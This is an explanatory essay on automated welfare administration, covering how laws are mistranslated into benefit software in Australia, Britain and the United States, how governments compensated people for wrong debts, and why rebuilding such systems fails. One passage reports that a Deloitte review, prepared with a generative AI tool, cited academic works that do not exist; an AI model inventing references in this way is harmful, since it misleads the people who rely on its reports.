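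The Indiana study relied only on ordinary administrative records and the fact that the new process reached some counties before others. Agencies often introduce new systems one office at a time for practical reasons. If they chose the order at random and compared enrolment, refusals and debts between offices on the old and new systems during the rollout, they could detect a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed. They could do so within months, while most claimants were still on the old system.

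## When the law and the software disagree: evidence from audits and courts

Before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that its averaging might be unlawful. In other programmes, those in charge took years to notice that the software was applying a rule that differed from the law. The software ran as its designers intended, so no crashes or strange results drew attention to the fault.

### How a statute becomes a program

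Policy staff turn a statute into guidance and then into business rules, which are written statements of what the software should do in each situation. Programmers write code from these rules and rarely from the statute. Testers check the code against the same rules, so if the rules misstate the law, the code can pass every test and still be unlawful.

Even a law that looks precise can change meaning when it is turned into software. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed over an hour's commute and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued none, and others issued one for every reading above the limit. A speed limit doesn't specify how long a driver must exceed it to get a ticket, or when one offence ends and the next begins, so the programmers had to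 decide. Results still varied, though less, among programmers who received a specification that lawyers had reviewed.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes the same problem in a working benefits system. In September 2004, Colorado began using new software to decide claims for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, causing hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law.

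Like Bovens and Zouridis, Citron regards the people who write such rules as policy makers. An American agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish the proposal and invite comments, but the public never saw Colorado's code. Citron's figures show that the mistakes came from translating the statutes into code, since the statutes were often clear. Whether the old caseworkers made fewer mistakes is not clear from her figures.

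Discretion is harder to translate into code than a formula. If a law says that an official "may" stop a payment, the official has to consider whether to stop it in this case. A program needs a definite instruction, and the simplest is to stop the payment every time. A parliament can also change a word of the law overnight, while the program stays the same until someone realises that the word matters and arranges to update it.

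### One word in Australian welfare law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) had both problems. The TCF, introduced in July 2018, is a set of rules and software that penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory activities such as job searches and appointments. Employment service providers contracted by the government set most of these activities and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason.

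People enter the "penalty zone" after five demerits in six months and two reviews of whether they can meet the requirements. They lose one week's payment for their first failure there and two weeks' payment for their second. After a third, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides on the penalties.

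The statute originally said that an official "must" impose the penalty if someone persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when there was no excuse. The notes to the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

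The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had not changed their practice. An official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the software cancelled the payment immediately. Officials never considered whether cancellation was appropriate, and the software included no step at which they could.

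The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled income support 985 times, affecting 964 people, before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused cancellations on 4 July 2024. The figure of 9,642 in a trade article is probably 964 followed by the footnote number 2.

This was a human-in-the-loop system in which a person examined every case before the payment stopped. The officials may have judged every excuse correctly, but their work did not protect against the unlawful step, which came after they had finished.

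Far fewer people were affected than by Robodebt, but they had little to fall back on. The main unemployment payment is below one common estimate of the Australian poverty line, and people whose payments were cancelled lost four weeks of it. First Nations people were 46 percent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. The missing discretion can't explain this gap by itself, because demerits from providers and earlier reviews determined who reached the penalty zone.

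### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR had asked for the amendment but planned no changes to the software, because it saw the amendment as a way to bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the software cancelled payments, while the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood what "may" would require. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

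Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021 it asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament a month later. Removing "must" was a small part of a large bill that both agencies were preparing in a hurry.

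The same Act also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a safeguard covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, no secretary had done so. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

Neither agency's quality checks found the fault. DEWR tested whether the software followed the business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no good evidence that DEWR tested whether those rules followed the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but it believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the checks were unlikely to flag it. Ghanem's formula covers errors and misses that occur together, and this is an extreme case because the checkers shared the mistaken belief of the people they were checking.

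Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. If the cancellations occurred at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 came after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have paused them immediately, but found that DEWR knew enough to act by March and that, by waiting, it had left job seekers to bear the risk.

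### Software that was hard to repair or pause

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) explains that the original design used a rules engine, which keeps rules separate from the rest of the program so that staff can change them more easily. Programmers had often bypassed it and written fixes directly into the code. By 2025 the system had thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code, and no full record of which parts carried out which rules. Any change required manual work across several databases and might break something else.

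In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept claimants in the penalty zone too long. They found a second error of the same kind in June 2021, and the two affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The fixes introduced a new fault, which wrongly penalised another 73 people. A separate flaw put 88 people into the penalty zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements.

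Deloitte called the system stable in the sense that it reliably ran as coded. Most of these faults were in the design, so a more reliable computer would still have applied the wrong rules. Deloitte found no evidence that programmers had ever included a way for officials to use discretion, and concluded that nobody could give assurance about the system's decisions.

Even stopping the software was difficult. In September 2024, DEWR paused another kind of cancellation, which applied to people who didn't get back in touch with their provider within four weeks, but the system still cancelled 45 people's payments. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks.

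The first edition of Deloitte's review cited academic works that do not exist, and Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool to prepare the review. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote to the firm about the errors. Deloitte states in the corrected edition that the changes do not affect its findings. The main conclusions don't depend on the false references, because the findings about the code rest on technical analysis and staff interviews, and the Ombudsman investigated the unlawful cancellations separately.

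The review's scope is a more serious limit. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) notes that Deloitte did not examine Services Australia's systems or human decision-making. The review therefore can't show how carefully officials considered people's excuses, or how often they would have chosen not to cancel a payment if they could.

### Compensation for a decision nobody made

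When software miscalculates a benefit, the agency can usually work out the right amount. DEWR could not do that here, because no official had ever exercised the discretion. It tried to reconstruct what would have happened, and offered compensation only to people it believed would have kept their payments if an official had applied the law properly.

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people. With help from Services Australia, it had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,964. The average payment was about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks of the basic unemployment payment, which suggests that most people received the missing benefit and little or nothing for debts, late fees or distress. DEWR did not recommend compensation for the other 313, and 54 of them sent more information for a second review.

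DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme requires evidence of each person's loss. This argument has some force, because a person who had found a job by the time the payment stopped may have lost nothing. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. He pointed out that the agencies had cancelled the payments unlawfully, regardless of what an official might have decided, and that people now had to find old records to correct the government's mistake.

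DEWR first wrote to the people affected in June 2025, eleven months after the pause in cancellations and more than three years after the earliest ones. The first letter did not include the date people had lost their payment, and the letter awarding compensation did not include the amount. In February 2025, seven months after these cancellations stopped, Services Australia was still warning at least some job seekers that it might cancel their payments.

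The 964 people are only those affected under one section of the Act. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, that agencies illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people, based on the group's own analysis. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations for failing to reconnect with a provider, but did not investigate how many were unlawful. DEWR has since widened its compensation process, and in October 2026 it began inviting applications from the people it considers most likely to be eligible. Others can apply without an invitation.

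On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed the cancellations for failing to reconnect and the suspensions for refusing work. The penalties that Parliament made discretionary in 2022, by changing one word of the law, remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Duggan (2026), expects them to return in the first quarter of 2027, with people making the decisions. On that schedule, the agencies will have taken almost five years to implement the change. Duggan told senators that these parts of the system were more complex to repair, Shepparton News reported.

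DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that officials will consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before they reduce or cancel a payment. Officials already took part in the old process, so the promise's value depends on whether the new one lets them leave a payment in place and gives them time to learn about the person's circumstances. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations say DEWR has not shown how its processes will prevent unlawful decisions. They also point out that providers and automated systems could still suspend payments throughout the pause.

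### Two paydays in one month

Software can also follow the regulations exactly and still produce an unlawful result. Britain's Universal Credit depends on a claimant's earnings in each monthly assessment period. The program takes earnings figures from employers' reports to the tax authority and counts wages in the period when the claimant receives them.

Suppose a woman's assessment period runs from the 28th of one month to the 27th of the next, and her employer pays her on the 28th. In October, the 28th is a Sunday, so the employer pays her on Friday the 26th. The period that began on 28 September contains two wage payments, and the following period contains none.

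Her total earnings are the same, but some claimants, such as parents, can earn a set amount each month before their benefit falls. In this invented example, she earns £1,000 a month and has an allowance of £300. She loses 63p of benefit for every pound she earns above that, the rate at the time of the court case.

| | One wage in each period | Two wages in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the first period | £1,000 | £2,000 |
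| Benefit reduction | £441 | £1,071 |
| Earnings in the second period | £1,000 | £0 |
| Benefit reduction | £441 | £0 |
| Total reduction | £882 | £1,071 |

She loses £189 over the two months, which is 63 percent of the allowance she could not use in the month without wages. Her income also becomes much harder to manage. If her benefit before any reduction is £1,200, she receives £129 for the first month and £1,200 for the second, instead of the usual £759 for each. This happens whenever a weekend or bank holiday moves her payday.

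Danielle Johnson and three other working single mothers challenged this in court. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had misread its regulations. In *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided that DWP had read them correctly, but that the government had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception for people in this position.

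DWP argued that Universal Credit relies on automation and on clear dates that a computer can apply. It said that an exception would mean changing the program, at some expense, and might lead other groups to ask for exceptions. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that the courts should rarely overturn decisions of this kind. But in her view the problem was predictable, was likely to affect tens of thousands of people, and recurred for the same claimants through no fault of theirs. It also worked against the benefit's aim of making work pay. She was not persuaded that the cost and difficulty of fixing the problem justified leaving it in place, and concluded that no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way.

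The government changed the regulations in November 2020 so that DWP could move one of the two wages into another period. The ruling has limits. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), the same court sided with DWP against a woman whose employer paid her every four weeks, which made her seem, under the monthly calculation, to earn too little to escape a cap on benefits. An agency can therefore still defend a rough rule by citing the needs of an automated system, but *Johnson* shows that a court may weigh those needs against the harm the rule causes.

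### Families and individuals in Medicaid

Another translation error was about whom to count. American states stopped most removals from Medicaid during the pandemic and resumed checking everyone's eligibility in 2023. Federal rules require a state to try to renew each person automatically from data it already holds, and to send a form only if that fails.

Many states' software checked eligibility for the household as a unit. Suppose a mother's pay has risen above the limit for adults, but her son still qualifies because the limit for children is higher. The state should renew the son automatically and ask only the mother for more information. Software that checks the household as a unit can't renew the mother automatically, so it sends a form for both of them and ends both people's insurance if nobody returns it.

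The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services wrote to every state about this problem in August 2023. About 30 states reported having it, and the agency estimated that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. Because states run separate systems, different teams had made the same mistake about the same rule.

A caseworker who looked at the son's file would have found an unreturned form, which is a normal reason to end coverage. The file would not have shown that the state should never have required him to return the form.

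### Why reviewers inside the software miss these faults

Software also influences the reasons reviewers give. In the United States, state examiners decide most initial claims for federal disability benefits. The Social Security Administration developed the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) to lead examiners through the steps in the regulations, such as checking whether the claimant is working or could return to a previous job. The tool then compiles their entries into a written explanation.

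eCAT's structure makes an examiner less likely to forget a required step and helps a later reviewer follow the reasoning. But examiners also record their reasons within that structure. If its designers left out a relevant question, the examiner might never consider it, and the explanation would still look complete. This risk comes from the design and does not show that eCAT has misstated the law.

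In Australia, the process left out the decision whether to cancel the payment at all. An official who doubted the process would have found no help in the agencies' procedures, because these hadn't changed either. A second official reviewing the file would have seen an unexcused failure followed by the usual penalty. As with Michigan's averaging rule, more time per file or training about automation bias would hardly have helped.

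To find these faults, a tester has to work out the result the law requires before looking at what the program does. Suppose that in April 2022 a tester had invented a case in which a man misses a nine o'clock appointment without an excuse but attends at two, and an official decides not to cancel his payment. The tester would have found no way to enter that decision. The test might have taken an afternoon, and would have revealed the fault before it harmed anyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends starting tests from the legislation and repeating them after every change to the system.

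A test family with an ineligible mother and an eligible son would have exposed the Medicaid error just as easily. Such tests cover only the situations testers think of, and they don't detect faults in the law itself. DWP's program would have passed a test against the Universal Credit regulations, because it counted both wages in the period the regulations required.

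## Correcting past decisions: evidence from repayment and recalculation schemes

Testing software against the legislation can reveal a fault before it harms anyone, but agencies often find faults after years of wrong decisions. Switching off the software leaves those decisions in force. A false debt stays on a person's file, and the agency can keep collecting it until someone corrects the record.

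Upol Ehsan and colleagues use the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects of an algorithm that persist after its withdrawal (*The Algorithmic Imprint*, 2022). They studied students in Bangladesh who were taking British A-levels in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams and an algorithm set the grades. The authorities soon withdrew the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead, but teachers had prepared those assessments for the algorithm, so it still influenced the results.

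The effects of a benefit system's past decisions remain mainly in debt records. To correct a wrong decision, an agency has to find the affected cases, recover the original facts, apply the right rule, reverse whatever followed from the decision, and pay the people it harmed. Each step needs staff who can work out what someone was entitled to, but agencies often cut those staff when they automated.

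### Rosemary Gay's debt

Rosemary Gay, a retired bookkeeper, received a Robodebt notice for more than A$64,000 in September 2016. She had kept every payslip and could see she had never received enough in benefits to owe that much. Eltham's *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster* recounts her evidence to the royal commission. She spent months giving her pay details to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, which reduced the debt to A$6,680. She asked for another reassessment, and the debt fell to A$120. Four years after the first notice, the government told her she owed nothing.

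Gay had all her records, so missing records can't explain these errors. The first recalculation was still A$6,560 too high, judging by Centrelink's next figure. An agency that counted completed recalculations would have recorded her case as corrected after the first one.

Officials may have made the final reduction to zero without ever working out what Gay owed. On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program*. It did this regardless of what each person actually owed. The timing of the announcement fits Gay's case.

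Deanna Amato got a quicker answer by going to court. Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her, reported that Centrelink recalculated her debt of A$2,754 and found she had been overpaid A$1.48. She was "stunned that it was recalculated so easily" once she had taken legal action. Most people with robodebts had no lawyer, and Centrelink could not realistically have given each of them the same attention. At the pace of its file reviews before Robodebt, reviewing 470,000 debts would have taken more than 23 years.

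### Refunding every averaged debt

Cancelling the debts avoided this work, so nobody had to find old payslips. Some people had probably been overpaid, but the government could not use averaged income to prove how much, so it dropped those claims along with the false ones.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment on compensation, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

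Even a refund that needs no calculation requires up-to-date bank account details. Services Australia's *Information about Robodebt* says that a small number of former customers still have to update their details before the agency can pay them.

Refunds also can't reverse what people did to raise the money. Moynihan reports that some took out loans, used up their credit cards or sold their cars. Someone who sold a car to pay A$2,000 and then lost a job because they had no transport would get the A$2,000 back, but not the car or the job. To compensate for such losses, an agency needs evidence about each person's life, which an automated debt scheme never collected.

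### Two settlements

The class action that began in November 2019 sought compensation on top of the refunds. The government paid about A$112 million in the first settlement, which the court approved in 2021. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that around 400,000 people received payments in late 2022. That is an average of about A$280 each. More than half got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50.

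The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office. Here, that meant officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the new settlement in June 2026. The gap between the two settlements suggests that people who accept compensation before an inquiry reports may get far too little.

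The new money includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Claimants can choose between two routes.

| | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A$1,750 if the government collected money the person did not owe; otherwise A$1,000 | Depends on the loss; capped at A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for most other non-financial harm |
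| Evidence | None for A$1,750; proof of some loss for A$1,000 | Details of each loss and supporting documents |
| Expected payment | October 2026 to March 2027 | From mid-2028 |

The dates come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, which the agency updated in October 2026. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 and wants an individual assessment will therefore have waited about 13 years.

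One objector told the court that victims had often been too poor to see a doctor at the time and would now struggle to prove psychiatric harm. The judge, Beach, expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents. Beach also wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme caused. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a robodebt materially contributed to that death.

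The first settlement paid people without requiring them to register, but the second required registration. By the time of the hearing, only about 116,000 people, or 34 percent of the class, had registered. The judge thought many of the others might struggle with any official process, and he did not take their failure to register as a sign that they were unhappy with the terms. Those who struggled could well be the same people who had been unable to answer the original Robodebt letters.

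Low registration leaves more money for each person who registered. After the litigation funder's commission of A$35 million and some smaller payments, about A$440 million remains, or roughly A$3,800 per registered person. If the whole class had registered, the average would have been about A$1,300, less than the higher fixed payment, though some members are not eligible for any payment. Any money left over returns to the government.

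Compensation can also affect a person's current benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. But benefits also depend on assets, and Services Australia tells recipients to report changes in their bank balances.

### Income apportionment

Australia's largest known set of miscalculated benefit debts began long before Robodebt. For about 30 years, when a payslip did not show which days a person had worked, the benefits agency spread the pay evenly over the period the payslip covered, a practice it called income apportionment. The law generally did not allow the agency to spread pay across two benefit fortnights in this way.

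In an invented example, a man's payslip shows A$700 for two weeks. He earned it all in the first week, which fell in one benefit fortnight, while the second week fell in the next. Apportionment assigns A$350 to each fortnight. As in the earlier Robodebt example, his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$150 a fortnight.

- If he was on benefit in both fortnights, his benefit should fall by A$275. Apportionment reduces it by A$100 in each, or A$200 in total, so he gains A$75.
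- If he first claimed benefit in the second fortnight, his benefit should not fall at all. Apportionment reduces it by A$100.

Robodebt averaged annual totals from the tax office, while apportionment used real payslips and moved income by days or weeks, so apportionment errors were usually smaller. But Klapdor notes in *Miscalculation*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, that officials calculated some Robodebt-era debts from payslips and probably apportioned many of those. A person who disproved an averaged debt by sending in payslips could therefore have received a second unlawful figure.

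The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts belonging to about 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion in total. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid 97 percent of them. Someone would have to open each file to find out whether income apportionment had actually changed the debt.

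### What a sample of 970 debts showed

Services Australia examined a sample of 970 debts and found that apportionment had affected 614 of them, or 63 percent. Only 409 of the 614 files held enough information for a recalculation. Staff did not ask employers or banks for more information, which might have allowed them to recalculate some of the other 205.

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Share |
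|---|---|---|
| Lower, but the person still owed something | 243 | 59% |
| The person owed nothing, or the agency owed them money | 29 | 7% |
| Higher | 126 | 31% |
| No change | 11 | 3% |

The median change was less than A$100, which supports the department's view that most people had a real debt of about the right size. But a median shows little about the largest errors. If 7 percent of all affected debts should have been zero, that is nearly 250,000 debts. The debts that staff could not recalculate may also differ from the ones they could.

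Services Australia says recalculating a debt takes from 7.5 hours for a simple one to 30 hours for a complex one. If the sample is representative, about 3.5 million debts would need recalculating. Even if all of them were simple, this would take 26 million hours, or a year's work for more than 15,000 people. The department says hiring more staff would not be enough, because the work needs expertise that few people have. It also expected to send about 2.6 million requests to employers and banks, some of which no longer exist.

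### Finding the right rule, and the decisions built on the wrong one

Staff could not simply have started this work in 2021, when the agency stopped raising such debts, because lawyers disagreed about the correct method. The old law counted income when a person "first earned, derived or received" it, and these events could fall in different fortnights. A tribunal rejected the department's reading in 2024. The Federal Court accepted it in July 2025, by a majority of two judges, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (Lye, 2026) reports that the High Court unanimously agreed with the department in June 2026.

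Meanwhile the government had paused about 160,000 debt recoveries, reviews and explanations. The Department of Social Services heard from people who couldn't get a loan, take a job or settle a relative's estate while a debt was unresolved. It estimated the cost of leaving the cases paused at A$196 million a year, valuing a year of life at A$245,000 and assuming that each paused case reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5 percent, a figure chosen for illustration rather than measured.

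Other agencies had relied on the same income calculations. For example, a mistake in a grandparent's benefit could affect a childcare subsidy, and some farm and disaster payments used the same rules. Correcting the first debt would not automatically correct these other payments.

Courts had also convicted people of fraud over debts that included apportioned income. A wrong amount may have influenced the sentence, though it doesn't prove that the person was honest. These people can ask Services Australia to recalculate the debt and then appeal, but the department has to rely on them to do so.

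### Making the old calculations lawful

The Australian government decided not to recalculate. Parliament's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* made the old calculations lawful after the fact and set up the *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, under which people can receive a small payment from Services Australia for each affected debt from September 2003 to December 2020.

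| Total debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than A$200 | The full amount of the debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

People have to apply by 29 January 2027. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue over the use of apportionment in that debt. The Council of Single Mothers and their Children warns in a fact sheet (CSMC, 2026) that applying does not remove the debt, and that Services Australia may ask people to start repaying it again. People can still ask for a review of the debt itself.

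The department expected applications from about 900,000 of the 3 million people who may have been affected, though some of the 3 million had debts too old for the scheme. It gave itself until June 2029 to process the applications because staff still have to check whether apportionment affected each debt.

Senior officials had compared this plan with the alternatives by scoring each from −3 to +3 for every group it would affect. For people with affected debts, they gave recalculation −2, a full waiver +1, a retrospective law alone 0, and a retrospective law with payments +2. These scores call for some caution because the officials worked for the government that would have had to pay for a waiver. Each score averaged fairness and speed, and left out accuracy and lawfulness. The officials assumed that a retrospective law would be lawful, which is true only because it changes the law that the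 old calculations broke. The Parliamentary Library (2025) accepted that recalculating or waiving every debt would be slow and expensive, but found no clear justification for the retrospective change in the material the government gave Parliament.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government also began with a flat payment, but a far larger one. In December 2020 it promised €30,000 to each parent whom the tax authority had wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. Parents who had lost more could ask for a full assessment of their file and then apply to a separate committee for further damages.

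A quick first payment made sense for families in serious financial trouble, but the full assessments were slow. Staff had to assemble old files and establish what the authority had done in each year, and parents waited years for a result. Around 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials later accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. The government had first set aside about €500 million, but later estimates of the cost exceeded €5 billion.

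Many of these parents had fallen behind on other bills because of the authority's demands, so their creditors could have taken the €30,000 as soon as it arrived. The government therefore cancelled debts to public bodies and paid off many private ones. This reversed more of the damage than compensation alone would have, but it also meant checking each creditor's claim.

Repayment could not undo some losses. A family may have lost its home, or the parents may have separated under the strain. An official can estimate what the house would now be worth, but can't know whether the parents would have stayed together without the debt.

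### Denmark's unclear debts

In Robodebt, the government could at least cancel every debt based on averaged income. Denmark had a harder problem with EFI, a system that automated the collection of money owed to public bodies, such as taxes and fines. The tax minister closed it in September 2015, two years after its launch, when government lawyers found that it had collected some debts unlawfully, including debts too old to enforce.

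Most of the debts in EFI had originated outside it. Many people did owe the money, but the records often lacked reliable information, such as the date a debt fell due. Without that date, officials could not tell whether the time limit for collecting the debt had passed. If they kept collecting, they would take some money unlawfully, but if they stopped, people who could pay would escape debts similar to those others had paid.

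Parliament extended the time limits so that claims would not expire while officials checked them, and the tax authorities wrote off some other claims. Staff had to correct the data before new software could use it, because otherwise the software would have collected the same doubtful debts.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose three people each repaid a debt of A$3,000. On the correct calculation, the first owed nothing, the second A$2,900 and the third A$3,300.

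| Remedy | Person who owed nothing | Person who owed A$2,900 | Person who owed A$3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reassessment | Gets A$3,000 | Gets A$100 | Owes A$300 more |
| Refund of every debt | Gets A$3,000 | Gets A$3,000 | Gets A$3,000 |
| Flat payment on the apportionment scale | Gets A$400 | Gets A$400 | Gets A$400 |
| Retrospective law alone | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |

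Individual reassessment is the only remedy meant to give each person the right amount, and the only one that would identify the first person and return all the money. It is also by far the slowest, and it can produce new errors, as Gay's case shows. It favours people who kept their records. An agency could reduce this unfairness by accepting a person's own account when the documents are gone and by promising not to increase anyone's debt, though both would cost money.

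Flat payments are faster because staff don't have to establish each person's loss. They also spare people from reliving a bad period to prove what it did to them. But they become less accurate the more losses vary, since a payment of A$400 can be more than one person lost and far less than another did. When people have to apply, flat payments also miss those who never hear of the scheme or can't face another form.

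The case for retrospective law is strongest when errors are old and small and go in both directions. Such a law takes effect at once, gives everyone certainty and protects people like the third person from a higher bill. But it leaves the first person A$3,000 worse off and makes an unlawful charge lawful. It may also give agencies less reason to check their legal authority, if officials come to expect Parliament to fix their mistakes.

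Refunding everything was a good choice for Robodebt, because an averaged annual income was poor evidence that a person owed anything. It is harder to defend for apportionment, because the government would have had to return about A$4 billion even though more than nine in ten of the affected debts in the sample remained after recalculation. Apportionment had not affected another third of the debts.

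The apportionment scheme's main weakness is that people whose debts contained large errors receive no more than others with the same size of debt. They can ask for a review, but most don't know that the error was large. Services Australia could look for features that the 29 debts in its sample had in common, such as a claim that began partway through a pay period, and recalculate similar debts without waiting for an application. That would direct its few expert staff to the cases where seven or more hours of work would make the most difference.

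These schemes also cover only failures that a government has admitted, usually after a court case, an inquiry or a public scandal. Apportionment went largely unchallenged for about three decades, and officials still don't know when or why it began.

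## Replacing the software: evidence from failed and successful rebuilds

Correcting old debts doesn't help the next claimant, whose case may go through the same software. If that software is too tangled to repair, the agency has to rebuild its functions in a new program. The new program must pay millions of people the right amount, though the agency often can't say exactly how the old one calculates those amounts.

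### What a new system has to reproduce

The law is an incomplete specification for the software. As in the speeding-ticket experiment, programmers have to make decisions that the law leaves open, such as how to round cents, how to treat a blank box on a form, and which date counts when a letter arrives late. After 30 years, the code may be the only complete record of those decisions, and it can be very hard to read. *Catala* (2022), a paper in a French computing bulletin, reproduces an expression from France's income tax program and states that only the person who wrote the expression could find the article of law behind it.

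Copying the old program line by line would keep all these decisions, including the unlawful ones. A perfect copy of the software behind Australia's job-seeker penalties would have kept cancelling payments without any step for discretion. Rebuilders therefore have to decide whether each odd result is a mistake or the right treatment of an unusual case. Experienced caseworkers could often tell which it is, but agencies that automated early have few of them left.

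Other organisations' software may depend on the program too. Suppose an old pension system sends a housing agency a zero for people with no other income, and the new one leaves the field blank. Both are sensible, but the housing agency's program might treat the blank as missing information and suspend a rent subsidy, which testing the pension system alone would not reveal.

Testing is also hard because people's circumstances combine in so many ways. If a benefit depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the claimant has a partner, a job or a disability, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. At one a minute, a full-time tester would need about ten years to check them all. Fewer than a dozen well-chosen cases can cover every combination of any two facts, but they could still miss a fault that appears only when three combine, such as for a widow who works part-time and has recently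 moved house.

### Australia's abandoned calculation engine

In 2019 the Australian government hired Infosys, an Indian technology company, to build the Entitlement Calculation Engine, which would work out who qualified for Centrelink's benefits and how much to pay them. iTnews reported in *Infosys proves new Centrelink entitlements calculation engine works* that the agency expected the engine to calculate more than half of all Centrelink payments by mid-2022.

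The engine started that November, on age pension claims only. According to iTnews' *Centrelink's Pega-based payments engine is live* (2023), it ran in "shadow mode" while the old engine made the same calculations. By late June 2023 it had processed 784 claims. The government wrote it off a month later, after spending A$191 million, or about A$244,000 per claim.

According to iTnews' *Centrelink's canned $191m engine took minutes to do what existing system did*, officials told a parliamentary committee that the new engine took minutes to produce results the old one produced in two seconds, and that it worked badly with other systems. At two minutes per calculation, the new engine would have needed 60 times as much computing time, which matters to an agency that has to recalculate millions of pensions whenever the rates change.

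Services Australia had also badly underestimated how many business rules the old system contained, according to InnovationAus' *Centrelink payments engine rebuild paused as budget runs dry*. This would be unsurprising if nobody had a full list of the rules outside the code. Without such a list, neither the agency nor a supplier knows how much there is to build, so the agency can't judge the supplier's price or timetable.

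The officials' main complaints were about speed and fit, so the case doesn't show that the new engine misapplied the law. But it shows the value of keeping the old system, because pensioners were still paid even though taxpayers lost a lot of money.

The old system was also in better condition than one might expect of a system being rebuilt. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that Services Australia had appropriately managed the risks of changing it during the redevelopment and made most changes on time and within budget. But the agency did not monitor what the system cost to run, so it could not know how much a replacement would save.

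### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada retired its old system for paying federal employees before the new one, Phoenix, worked. Calculating pay has much in common with calculating benefits. A 2018 audit by Canada's Auditor General found that the software had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules. To stay within budget, the project's managers removed some functions, including one for retroactive pay, and they cancelled a trial in one department.

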